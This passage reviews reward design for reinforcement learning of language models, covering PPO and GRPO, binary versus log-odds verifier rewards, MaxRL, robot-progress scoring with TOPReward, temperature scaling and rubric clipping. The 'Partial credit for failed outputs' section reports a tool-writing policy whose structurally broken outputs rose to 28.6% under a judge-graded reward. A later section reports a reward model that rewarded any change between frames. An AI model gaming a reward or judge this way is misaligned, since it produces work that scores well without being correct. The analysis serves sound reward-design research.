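Most of the benefit of bounded rewards seems to depend on PPO, whose critic is harder to train when rewards are large and variable. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict, but the limit is about a million with the settings they used, so the theorem explains little. Their experiments are better evidence. With PPO, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero when trained on raw scores but remained stable with PAR. The differences were smaller with GRPO, which has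 no critic. Llama-3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores, but Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). PAR mainly stopped later checkpoints from getting worse, and did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. All of these experiments used dialogue data rather than reasoning tasks.

GRPO's normalisation may also help explain the smaller effect, since it enlarges the reward differences that a sigmoid has flattened. A binary reward gives every accepted response the same value, so GRPO has no differences among them to enlarge. With GRPO, a binary reward therefore gives responses no extra credit for scoring further above the threshold, while a sigmoid still does.

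### Partial credit for failed outputs

Many training programs add a judge's graded score to a hard check. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe how this can go wrong. They trained a language model to write small software tools, each made up of a Python function and a schema, a description that other models read to call the function. A program checked whether the function named in the schema existed in the code, and a judge model graded the tool's quality. The judge's grade had a weight of 0.5 in the total reward.

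If the named function was missing, the tool was useless and the check gave it 0. The scoring code only halved the judge's grade, however. A broken tool with a grade of 0.4 after this reduction earned

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

in total. In one run, the share of tools that failed the structural check jumped from 2.6% at the fifth training step to 23.9% at the sixth and 28.6% at the seventh.

The 0.2 probably did not cause this jump. Training reinforces a response only if its reward is above the group mean, and the average reward for building tools in that run was between 1.4 and 2.1. Tam and colleagues also write that the program stopped failed outputs before the judge saw them, which conflicts with the calculation. Their other explanation, which avoids this conflict, is that the judge gave high grades to code with many helper functions, and that the names in the code and the schema diverged as the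 policy wrote more of these functions.

GRPO's advantage calculation matters most when every response in a group fails. If one of eight broken tools gets 0.2 and the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a single correct response would get among seven failures.

Tam and colleagues recommend gating, which sets the judge's score to zero whenever the hard check gives zero. This stops the policy from earning anything for a broken tool, but it also makes the rewards identical when all the tools in a group are broken. Alternatively, the judge can be used only to break ties between tools that pass. Tam and colleagues also added the rule about function names to the judge's prompt, with examples of violations.

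### Groups in which every response passes or fails

The main objection to binary rewards is that groups whose responses all receive the same reward give the policy nothing to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO, reports that the number of prompts with only correct responses keeps growing during training. Each batch then contains fewer useful prompts, and its gradient becomes noisier. Supporters of binary rewards can answer that the policy has nothing left to learn from a group of correct responses, provided the verdicts are right. To address the wasted computation and the hard prompts, they propose changing the algorithm rather than the score.

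DAPO's solution is dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and generating responses until the batch is full, discarding every group in which all responses pass or all fail. With this filter, training reached the same performance in fewer steps. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to agents that search for information. The filter requires extra generation, which *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes as a substantial increase in computation. If a policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and writes 16 responses per group, about 85% of the groups contain no success, so the program must generate nearly seven groups to keep one.

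Filtering also changes what the policy learns from hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that filtering amplifies the average advantage of incorrect responses more than that of correct ones. On a hard prompt, a group with a correct response almost always contains failures too, so the filter rarely removes correct responses. Incorrect responses usually come from groups with only failures, where every advantage is zero, and the filter removes these groups. The incorrect responses that remain all have negative advantages, which makes the average penalty about seven times as large in the example with a 1% success rate. The policy therefore learns mostly to avoid the failures it has seen, and less to repeat its rare successes.

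*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or MaxRL, instead gives more weight to prompts with a low success rate. Let s be the probability that one of the policy's responses to a prompt passes. With binary rewards the average reward is s, so ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient ∇s. MaxRL aims to maximise log s, as supervised learning usually does:

∇ log s = (1/s) ∇s

A prompt with a success rate of 1% thus counts 100 times as much as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that s is unknown, and an estimate from a few responses is often zero. MaxRL gets around this by expanding the logarithm as a series:

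log s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − s)^k is the probability that k responses all fail. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping T terms and differentiating them multiplies ∇s by the weight

1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − s)^T) / s

A small change to the usual gradient estimate produces this weight. Suppose K of N responses pass. The ordinary policy gradient sums ∇ log π(y | x) over the passing responses and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. Since s is the total probability of all correct responses, ∇s/s is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over correct responses. The K passing responses are a random sample of these, so their average is an unbiased estimate of ∇s/s when at least one response passes. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the estimate is zero otherwise. The expected estimate is therefore (1 −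 (1 − s)^N)∇s/s, which gives the weight above with T = N.

| Success rate s | Ordinary RL | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, T = 16 | Exact log s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group mean, so the advantage becomes (reward − group mean) / group mean. GRPO uses the same formula but divides by the standard deviation instead. One success among eight responses gets an advantage of 7 in MaxRL, compared with 2.65 in GRPO.

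*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, MaxRL, did better than GRPO on several tasks. On generated mazes, a small model trained by MaxRL with 16 responses per prompt did better than one trained by GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes through the data. Two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained by MaxRL on about 50,000 mathematics problems, matched or beat their GRPO counterparts on all four benchmarks in the main comparison. Their answers also stayed more varied, so they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to find a correct one. All these tasks had exact checks, and with a fallible verifier MaxRL's reweighting would amplify a rare false pass.

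Neither method learns from a group without a success. With a success rate of 0.1%, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain only failures. Dynamic sampling discards these groups, and MaxRL sets their gradient to zero because it averages over successes and there are none. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one of the failures with an earlier correct response to the same prompt, but this requires the policy to have solved the prompt before. On a prompt the policy has never solved, a binary reward gives every attempt a zero. No reweighting can then show which attempt came closest, because that requires a score that differs among failures.

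## The case for rewards on the log-odds scale

The four rejected responses discussed earlier have log-odds from −10 to −4, so the verifier assigns the best one odds of being correct about 400 times those of the worst. Supporters of log-odds rewards want the policy to learn from that difference. They make the same argument about accepted responses, where the log-odds can still vary after the probability has saturated at 1.

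Log-odds need no extra computation. *OSCAR* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that match a reference picture and a requested change, such as a slice of cake without its toppings. Its verifier answers "yes" or "no" for each candidate image, and the score is the sigmoid of the log-odds. Leaving out the sigmoid would give the log-odds themselves, D.

### Four rewards and their slopes

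Between the probability and the log-odds lie two other rewards, each of which is flat on only one side.

| Reward | Slope in D | Slope at D = −8 | Slope at D = 0 | Slope at D = 8 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0 to 1 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | no floor, ceiling at 0 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | floor at 0, no ceiling |
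| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no floor, no ceiling |

A policy gradient does not use these slopes directly, but they show how far apart the rewards of two responses with similar log-odds will be. With p as the reward, only differences near the borderline count for much. The reward log p separates rejected responses and treats accepted ones as nearly equal, while −log(1 − p) does the opposite. The log-odds are the sum of these two rewards:

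D = log p − log(1 − p)

Their slopes, 1 − p and p, add up to 1 everywhere.

GRPO's normalisation preserves these patterns. For four responses with log-odds of 12, 8, 4 and −4, log p gives advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, almost the same as a binary reward would give. −log(1 − p) gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, much closer to those from D. In a group of rejected responses, log p and D give nearly identical advantages. Someone who only wants a signal from failed attempts can therefore use log p and keep a ceiling on the reward.

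*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the probability that a policy itself assigns to the correct answer. Models trained with that probability as the reward had very poor perplexity, a measure of how little probability a model gives to a text. The paper's explanation is that a correct answer with a probability of 0.01 earns hardly more than one with a probability of 0. On a log scale, the difference is large. For example, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by 0.0099, but their natural logarithms differ by 4.6.

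Among accepted responses, the case for log-odds depends on how much rare errors matter. If the verifier is calibrated, a response with log-odds of 8 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrong, and one with log-odds of 12 about 1 in 160,000. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but if a task takes 1,000 steps, the chance of completing it without an error is 71.5% when each step has log-odds of 8 and 99.4% when each has log-odds of 12. With the probability as the reward, the policy earns almost no extra reward for this improvement.

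When D is the reward, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by

exp(D/β) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, it weights responses by their odds of being correct, whereas log p would weight them by their probability of being correct.

The case for log-odds rewards assumes that differences between high log-odds are informative, but Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's probabilities were already unreliable above 0.8.

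The sign of the reward also matters when a program adds up rewards over many steps. Each extra step raises the total if the reward is −log(1 − p), which favours long episodes, and lowers it if the reward is log p, which favours stopping early. Log-odds can be positive or negative, so they don't inherently favour either.

### Origins in adversarial learning

The flat ends of these functions caused problems in training long before language models judged one another. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained a generator, which produces fake examples such as images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability p that an example is real. In the original formulation, the generator minimises log(1 − p), which is the same as maximising −log(1 − p). Early in training the fakes are easy to spot, so p is close to 0 and this objective is almost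 flat just when the generator has most to learn. The paper therefore suggested maximising log p instead, which is also the objective of the prover of Anil and colleagues.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used the full log-odds as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what reward an expert is pursuing from examples of the expert's behaviour. Their discriminator estimates the probability p that an action came from the expert rather than from the policy, using the formula

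p = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where f is a learned function of the situation and the action, and π is the probability that the policy takes that action. The reward is

log p − log(1 − p) = f − log π

The first term is the learned reward, and the second encourages the policy to keep its behaviour varied.

In this method, when the discriminator is optimal, the log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability of taking the action and the policy's. As the policy comes to match the expert, this ratio approaches 1 and the reward approaches 0. Training also updates the discriminator continually, so an action that the policy overuses soon loses its reward. A fixed verifier that answers yes or no has neither property, so its log-odds can keep growing as the policy changes. The 2017 method is therefore a precedent for log-odds rewards but does not justify using them with a fixed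 verifier.

### TOPReward

The idea has come back in robotics, where a reward at the end of a task says little about which movements helped. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, estimate progress with vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. They show the model the beginning of a robot's video, followed by a statement that the video shows the robot completing a given task. The prompt then asks whether the statement is true and ends just before the answer. The score for the first t frames is

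r = log P("True")

Repeating this for longer and longer beginnings of the video, called prefixes, gives a curve of the robot's progress. Chen and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 for plots and for measuring progress. Rescaling requires the whole video, so a robot learning as it acts would have to use the raw score.

They chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed attempts than that of any other token. They also tried scoring the probability of the instruction, but this worked less well. They suspect the model gives a high probability to any object it has seen. If the task is to peel an apple, for instance, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

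Their main comparison is with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a model a video's frames in shuffled order and prompts it to write a progress figure for each. They measure the rank correlation between the score and time, which is 1 if the score rises throughout the video and about 0 if the score is unrelated to time. They tested on 497 successful episodes from ManiRewardBench, a set of robot videos that Chen and colleagues collected, and on 33 datasets from the public Open X-Embodiment collection. Robometer is a reward model trained on robot data.

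| Method | Model | ManiRewardBench | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.619 | 0.525 |
| GVL | Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | 0.572 |
| TOPReward | Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | 0.430 |
| Robometer | 4B | 0.858 | 0.838 |

With the open models, token probabilities contained far more information about progress than the numbers the models wrote. However, GVL also shuffles the frames, so the difference may not come entirely from how the score is read. The comparison also does not show that a logarithm is better than a plain probability, because both put the prefixes in the same order and P("True") would have the same rank correlation in exact arithmetic.

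A score that rises with clip length regardless of the task would also do well on successful episodes. To check for this, Chen and colleagues paired 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The mean score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in the geometric mean probability from 0.19 to 0.006. In a second test, they scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and rescaled the table of scores so that every row and column summed to 1. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the correct pairs averaged 0.42, compared with 0.05 expected by chance and 0.149 for Robometer. The score clearly depends on the instruction, but these tests compare levels, and a score that is lower for the wrong instruction could still rise with clip length.

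For detecting success, Chen and colleagues turn to log-odds proper. They calculate the margin for each prefix

m = log P("True") − log P("False")

and subtract the average margin of the first three prefixes from that of the last three. They also ask directly whether the whole video shows a success and calculate log P("Yes") − log P("No"). The final score is the sum of the two results, after putting both on a common scale.

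Here the choice of scale can change the ranking. A video whose margin climbs from −9 to −3 gains 6 in log-odds but only 0.05 in probability. One that climbs from −1 to 1 gains 2 in log-odds and 0.46 in probability. The second video ranks higher by probability, but the first ranks higher by log-odds even though it ends with a firm rejection. The direct question about the whole video can help correct such cases.

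On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the combined score ranked a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B and 96.5% with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 93.0% for Robometer. These are good results for models with no training on the task, but the comparison does not include the same score built from probabilities. In a separate robot-training experiment, Chen and colleagues turned increases in log P("True") into training weights, which they capped to keep training stable.

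### The chat template

TOPReward works much worse when the prompt is in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models normally receive text in such a template, but Chen and colleagues leave it out so that the model continues the sentence that asks for the answer. When they added it, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean rank correlation over three robot datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500. On one of these datasets, which covers two-armed robots, it fell from 0.947 to 0.269. Molmo2-8B's mean fell from 0.652 to 0.523. Google's interface for Gemini always applies a template, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why TOPReward did worse than GVL with that model.

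One possible cause is that P("True") depends on more than the choice between true and false. *OSCAR* distinguishes the probability of "yes" among all tokens from its share of "yes" and "no" alone, and only the second equals the sigmoid of the log-odds. In the case of TOPReward,

log P("True") = log p + log(P("True") + P("False"))

The second term falls when the model is likely to begin its reply with some other word. A template could easily have this effect, because it prompts the model to write a reply instead of a one-word completion. If the size of the effect varies between prefixes, it also disturbs the order of the scores. The margin between "True" and "False" cancels this term. Chen and colleagues tested the template only with the probability of "True", so their results don't show whether the margin would have worked better.

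### The dispute over saturation

In July 2026, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reported much weaker results for TOPReward. On 500 robot videos from RoboRewardBench, TOPReward's rank correlation was 0.565 with Qwen 3.6 as the model. Two trained reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, reached 0.780 and 0.877. The paper's own method, which asks for a grade and averages the possible grades weighted by their probabilities, reached 0.966. The paper attributes TOPReward's weaker result to P("True") tending to reach 1.0 almost immediately, after which it can no longer track progress through attempts that eventually fail.

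Saturation in the sigmoid cannot by itself explain the gap between 0.942 and 0.565, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The gap must come from rounding, the prompt, the model or the data.

Rounding can turn a rising score into a row of ties. Suppose a program scores n prefixes, the score rises correctly at first, and the last k scores all round to 1. If tied scores share a rank, the correlation with time is

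√(1 − (k³ − k)/(n³ − n))

With ten prefixes, the correlation is 0.94 when the last five tie, 0.70 when the last eight tie and 0.52 when the last nine tie. Rounding alone could produce a correlation of 0.565, but only if the score reached exactly 1 after the first or second prefix, which would fit the description of a score that saturates almost immediately. Taking the logarithm afterwards would not break the ties, since the logarithm of 1 is 0 for every tied prefix. Calculating the margin from the original logits would recover the order if the margin was still rising.

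If the digits lost to rounding contained only noise, keeping them would lower the expected correlation. For example, it is 0.70 when the last eight of ten scores are tied, but 0.49 when those eight are in random order.

The prompt is an equally plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues saw a drop to 0.500 when they added a chat template, so a template in the later test could explain the whole gap. The two explanations also predict different scores. A template that encourages other replies lowers P("True"), but the later test found it close to 1. In the original experiments, the probability averaged only 0.19 on successful episodes with the correct instruction, which suggests that the score was often far from saturated.

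The problem may be Qwen 3.6's confidence. Poor vision is an unlikely cause, because the model tracked progress well when asked for a grade. The question is whether the robot has completed the task, and the correct answer is "no" until the last moments of a successful video. A perfect verifier with extreme confidence would answer "no" for most of the video and "yes" at the end, so its probability would reveal little about progress in between. TOPReward depends on a gradual fall in the model's confidence that the task is unfinished, which a more capable model might not show. The evidence on model size is mixed, since Qwen3-VL-32B did worse than the 8B version on ManiRewardBench and slightly better on Open X-Embodiment.

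A score of 1 early in the video is a different failure, because the verifier is confidently wrong. *D&A* (2026) finds that vision-language models used as reward models without training often assume that the robot has succeeded. In one example, a model had to write rewards for a video of a robot "unfolding" a shirt, although the robot was folding it. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. TOPReward's prompt may encourage the same assumption, since it begins with the statement that the video shows the robot completing the task.

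The data also differ. Chen and colleagues measured progress only on successful episodes, while the remark about attempts that eventually fail suggests that the later test included failures. Rank correlation with time is a questionable measure for failed episodes, because a good score should stop rising when the robot drops the object. But the data probably explain only part of the gap, because Robometer's correlation was only 0.08 lower on RoboRewardBench than on ManiRewardBench, while TOPReward's was 0.38 lower than its ManiRewardBench result with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.30 lower than its result with Qwen3-VL-32B.

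A third test also found weaker results. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) ran TOPReward on two sets of simulated robot tasks, LIBERO and MetaWorld, using the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. The average Kendall rank correlations were 0.20 and 0.22 on one set. On the other, they were 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger. Kendall correlations are usually lower than the kind used in the other two tests. The two models' squared errors were nevertheless identical to two decimal places on both sets. One would expect this if both models' probabilities were close to the same extreme, with differences too small to affect the error but large enough to change the order.

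The saturated score still carried some information in the July test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* compared pairs of videos in which robots had made different amounts of progress on the same task. TOPReward picked the better video in 74.7% of pairs, and a judge that printed a grade did so in 70.8%. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, raised the judge's accuracy to 87.4%.

Recording the log-odds for each prefix would help distinguish between these explanations. If D keeps rising with the robot's progress after P("True") has reached 1, the verifier's answer still contains information about that progress, and using D as the reward would recover it. If D levels off or drifts at random, the answer no longer contains that information, and changing the scale cannot restore it.

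## The case for temperature scaling and clipping

A plain sigmoid levels off at the same log-odds for every verifier, whatever range its scores cover. Raw log-odds are unbounded, so one extreme score can outweigh everything else. Supporters of temperature scaling and clipping keep the score bounded but adjust the bounds to suit the verifier.

Temperature scaling stretches the sigmoid so that it levels off at more extreme log-odds. Clipping leaves log-odds within a chosen interval unchanged and moves any outside it to the nearest endpoint.

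### From binary verdicts to log-odds

With a temperature T, the reward is σ(D/T), where σ is the sigmoid. As noted earlier, it approaches the binary verdict as T shrinks towards zero. As T grows, D/T approaches zero, where the sigmoid is close to a straight line:

σ(D/T) = 1/2 + D/(4T) − D³/(48T³) + …

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the 1/2, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor 1/(4T). When the cubic and higher terms are negligible, the advantages are therefore the same as with log-odds rewards. This requires T to be at least as large as the largest log-odds in the group. At D = T the linear approximation gives 0.75 and the sigmoid gives 0.73, but at D = 2T they give 1.00 and 0.88.

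The four rejected responses discussed earlier, with log-odds from −10 to −4, get these advantages:

| T | D = −10 | D = −8 | D = −6 | D = −4 | Standard deviation of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.55 | +1.73 | 0.00014 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.66 | −0.37 | +1.72 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | −1.18 | −0.58 | +0.29 | +1.48 | 0.073 |
| 8 | −1.29 | −0.49 | +0.40 | +1.38 | 0.058 |
| 32 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.44 | +1.34 | 0.017 |
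| Log-odds, no sigmoid | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 | 2.24 |

The temperature determines whether training makes the response at −6 more or less likely. That response's advantage is negative at T = 1, almost exactly zero at T = 2 and positive above that.

At T = 0.5 the rewards are close to binary, but the advantages differ from those of binary verdicts, which would be zero for all four responses. Instead, the advantages are nearly the same as for one success and three failures, because normalisation enlarges even tiny differences. They approach those of binary verdicts only if the group contains both acceptances and rejections, or if rounding or the constant added to the standard deviation makes the differences negligible.

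The last column matters for methods that do not divide by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes one that uses graded rewards, subtracts the group mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. Responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ far more in quality than responses with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages. In a diagnostic run, leaving out the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

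In a method of this kind, temperature changes the size of the update as well as its shape. For the four rejected responses, the standard deviation at T = 4 is about ten times as large as at T = 1, so the reward variance, which Razin and colleagues linked to training speed, is nearly 100 times as large. Above T = 4, all the rewards move closer to one half and the standard deviation falls again. A higher temperature also narrows the gap between confident acceptances and confident rejections. Responses with log-odds of 8 and −8 have rewards 0.9993 apart at T = 1, 0.76 apart at T = 4 and 0.46 apart at T = 8. The best temperature for a group of rejected responses is therefore too high for a group with clear successes and failures.

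### Why temperature cannot reorder candidates

Dividing log-odds by the same positive T preserves their order, and so does applying the sigmoid. Reranking by a single binary score therefore gives the same result at any temperature.

Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, apply the same reasoning to a small model that detects anomalies in computer logs. They point out that a positive temperature cannot change the model's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 or its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case). The temperature changes only the probabilities and the decisions at other thresholds.

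The argument holds only if T is the same for every candidate. Khan and Misri found that their model's probabilities needed an extra temperature of 0.75 on questions with three to five options and 4.20 on questions with eleven or more. Dividing yes/no scores by these temperatures would change a score of 3 in the first group to 4 and a score of 6 in the second to 1.43, reversing their order. Reranking several answers to one question avoids this problem because they all share a temperature, but the problem remains when a program selects the least certain answers from many questions for human review.

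### Where temperature changes the result

Adding scores together is the most important exception. In the earlier example of two criteria, response A has log-odds of 12 and −1, and response B has 3 and 3. At T = 3, B has the higher total, 1.46 to 1.40. At T = 4, A leads by 1.39 to 1.36, because the higher temperature lets A's very high score on one criterion make up for its low score on the other.

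A similar thing happens when the verifier's score is only one part of the reward. Suppose a response with log-odds of 8 gets a bonus of 0.05 for brevity and one with log-odds of 12 gets no bonus. Their probabilities differ by 0.0003, so the first response has the higher total reward. At T = 4 the scores are 0.88 and 0.95, and the second response has the higher total because this gap is larger than the bonus.

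Changing the temperature also changes which responses a fixed threshold accepts. A threshold of 0.9 requires log-odds before scaling of at least 2.2 at T = 1 and 8.8 at T = 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.63 at T = 4 would accept the same responses as 0.9 at T = 1. Betthauser and colleagues counted errors made with at least 0.9 confidence on logs from a system that was not in the training data. Fitting a temperature on other data reduced confident false alarms from 84 to 1, but reduced confidently missed anomalies only from 2,105 to 1,912.

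Finally, temperature can separate scores that rounding would make identical. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) studied how finely an operator can set the confidence threshold above which a system accepts answers automatically. Of the nine language models they tested on yes/no questions from three benchmarks, only Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini gave access to token probabilities. For these two, 65% to 94% of answers had a confidence (the larger of p and 1 − p) above 0.99. After rounding to four decimals, test sets of about 300 questions had only 24 to 91 distinct confidence values.

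Sun and colleagues then fitted temperatures between 1.9 and 6.8, which raised the number of distinct values to between 46 and 91. The effect was larger when they restricted the operator to 200 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. With a maximum error rate of 5%, temperature scaling increased the share of questions GPT-4o-mini could answer automatically from at most 5% to between 63 and 75%. Almost all of its answers had scored above the last few thresholds, and scaling lowered the scores to a range where the thresholds could separate them.

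With exact thresholds, temperature scaling did not change the ranking, the ties or the share of questions answered at each error rate. A program that stores log-odds at full precision and chooses its own cut-off therefore gains nothing from it in this setting. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are upper bounds, because Sun and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best threshold.

The program also has to apply the temperature before it rounds the probabilities, because no temperature can separate two scores already stored as 1. At T = 4, bfloat16 rounds probabilities to 1 only above log-odds of about 25, instead of about 6.2, so responses with log-odds of 8 and 12 no longer tie.

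### Calibration and spread

People choose a temperature either to calibrate the scores or to spread them out. Calibration requires examples with known labels, and the best T minimises the average loss, which is log(1 + exp(−D/T)) when the right answer is "yes" and log(1 + exp(D/T)) when it is "no". Spreading the scores out requires only the scores, because a T close to the typical size of the log-odds puts most of them on the sloping part of the sigmoid.

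The two can give very different values. If a verifier's log-odds are always 12 or −12 and it is right 90% of the time, calibration requires σ(12/T) = 0.9, which gives T = 5.5. At 99% accuracy the best T is 2.6, and at 99.99% it is 1.3, so calibration softens the scores less when the verifier is more accurate.

Calibration also doesn't help separate this verifier's responses. Every accepted response scores 0.9 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, and after group normalisation the advantages are the same as with binary verdicts.

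Choosing a temperature to spread out the scores makes them misleading as probabilities. At T = 8, log-odds of 12 become a score of 0.82, although a calibrated verifier that gave log-odds of 12 would be wrong only once in about 160,000 cases. This does no harm in GRPO, which uses only the relative sizes of rewards, but it matters if another part of the program uses the score as the probability of being correct. Calibration also happened to spread out the scores of Sun and colleagues' two models, because the models were overconfident.

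The temperature fitted to saturated scores also depends on how the scores were stored. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals. In the group of questions that needed the most softening, 99% had at least one option with a recorded probability of exactly 0. The fit uses logarithms, so they had to replace each 0 with a small number. The fitted temperature was 4.20 when they used one billionth, 2.84 with one millionth, and 2.25 with half the rounding step. Calibration improved by about the same amount each time, but the amount of softening depended on this arbitrary choice. Khan and Misri recommend recording the logits.

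### Adding up a rubric

Fan and colleagues examine what goes wrong when a program adds up scores for several criteria. They write a judge's log-odds for criterion k as

D_k = a_k + Δ_k Y_k + ε_k

Y_k is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. a_k is the judge's average score for responses that fail the criterion, and Δ_k, the reward gain, is how much higher the average is for responses that meet the criterion. ε_k is the remaining deviation in a particular response's score. The gain varies because judges are more decisive on some criteria than others. For example, a judge may score more confidently on whether a response includes a title than on whether its tone is friendly.

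If the reward R is the average score over K criteria, the difference between responses i and j splits exactly into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B = Δ̄ (S_i − S_j) / K

G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk)

E = (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk)

S is the number of criteria a response meets and Δ̄ is the average gain. B is the difference that would remain if all criteria had equal gains and there were no deviations. It favours the response that meets more criteria, as long as the average gain is positive. G favours the response that meets the criteria with large gains, and E collects the deviations. A pair is ranked correctly when B, G and E add up to a positive number for the better response.

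Suppose three criteria have gains of 18, 8 and 7, and the judge gives every unmet criterion −6. Response i meets the second and third criteria, so its scores are −6, 2 and 1. Response j meets only the first, so its scores are 12, −6 and −6. With no deviations, B is 3.67 and G is −4.67. The total is −1, so the worse response, j, wins because the judge assigns very high confidence to the one criterion it meets.

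Fan and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, log-odds ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when G favoured the worse one.

Rescaling each criterion so that all gains are equal makes G zero, but it made log-odds rankings worse in a test that used the true labels, which nobody would have in practice. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 22.0% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Rescaling divides each criterion's scores by its gain, which magnifies the deviations where the gain is small, so the error moves from G to E.

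### Clipping to the group's own range

Clipping limits both G and E without dividing by anything, most simply with a fixed bound. *LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason over long texts, using a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping the reward at −1 modestly raised the model's score on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains in all five subsets. However, this reward is not a verifier's log-odds.

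Fixed bounds are risky for log-odds because judges use different ranges. Fan and colleagues tested a ceiling and a floor at zero. The ceiling cut the share of groups ranked correctly from 75.3% to 32.4% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric. With Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6, the floor cut it from 37.0% to 19.7%. Their own method, Dual-Center Clipping, takes its bounds from the scores of the group it is ranking:

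1. Collect the log-odds of all responses on all criteria for one prompt and sort them.
2. Consider every cut that separates the list into lower and higher scores, without splitting equal values.
3. For each cut, find the median of the lower part and the median of the upper part. Add up the distances of all scores from the median of their own part.
4. Choose the cut with the smallest total, and call its two medians c₋ and c₊. If several cuts tie, take the lowest.
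5. Replace scores below c₋ with c₋ and scores above c₊ with c₊, then average over the criteria.

In the example above, the sorted scores are −6, −6, −6, 1, 2 and 12. The best cut falls between −6 and 1, so the bounds are −6 and 2. Clipping lowers the score of 12 to 2 and changes nothing else. Response j's total falls from 0 to −10, while response i's stays at −3, so the better response now has the higher total.

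With clipping, no single criterion can change the difference between two average scores by more than (c₊ − c₋)/K. Because the bounds are medians, about half of all scores are at or beyond them, whatever range the judge uses. With a plain sigmoid, between 57% and 94% of the scores had probabilities above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and dataset. The method needs no labels, and a program can recompute the bounds for every group as the policy changes during GRPO.

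### Ranking results

Fan and colleagues compared the scores on 417 groups of responses from PointRubric and 565 from RubricHub-6. Each RubricHub-6 group has six responses and 16 criteria, and its labels come from a model rather than people. The table gives the percentage of groups that each score ranked without error.

| Score | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
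|---|---|---|---|---|
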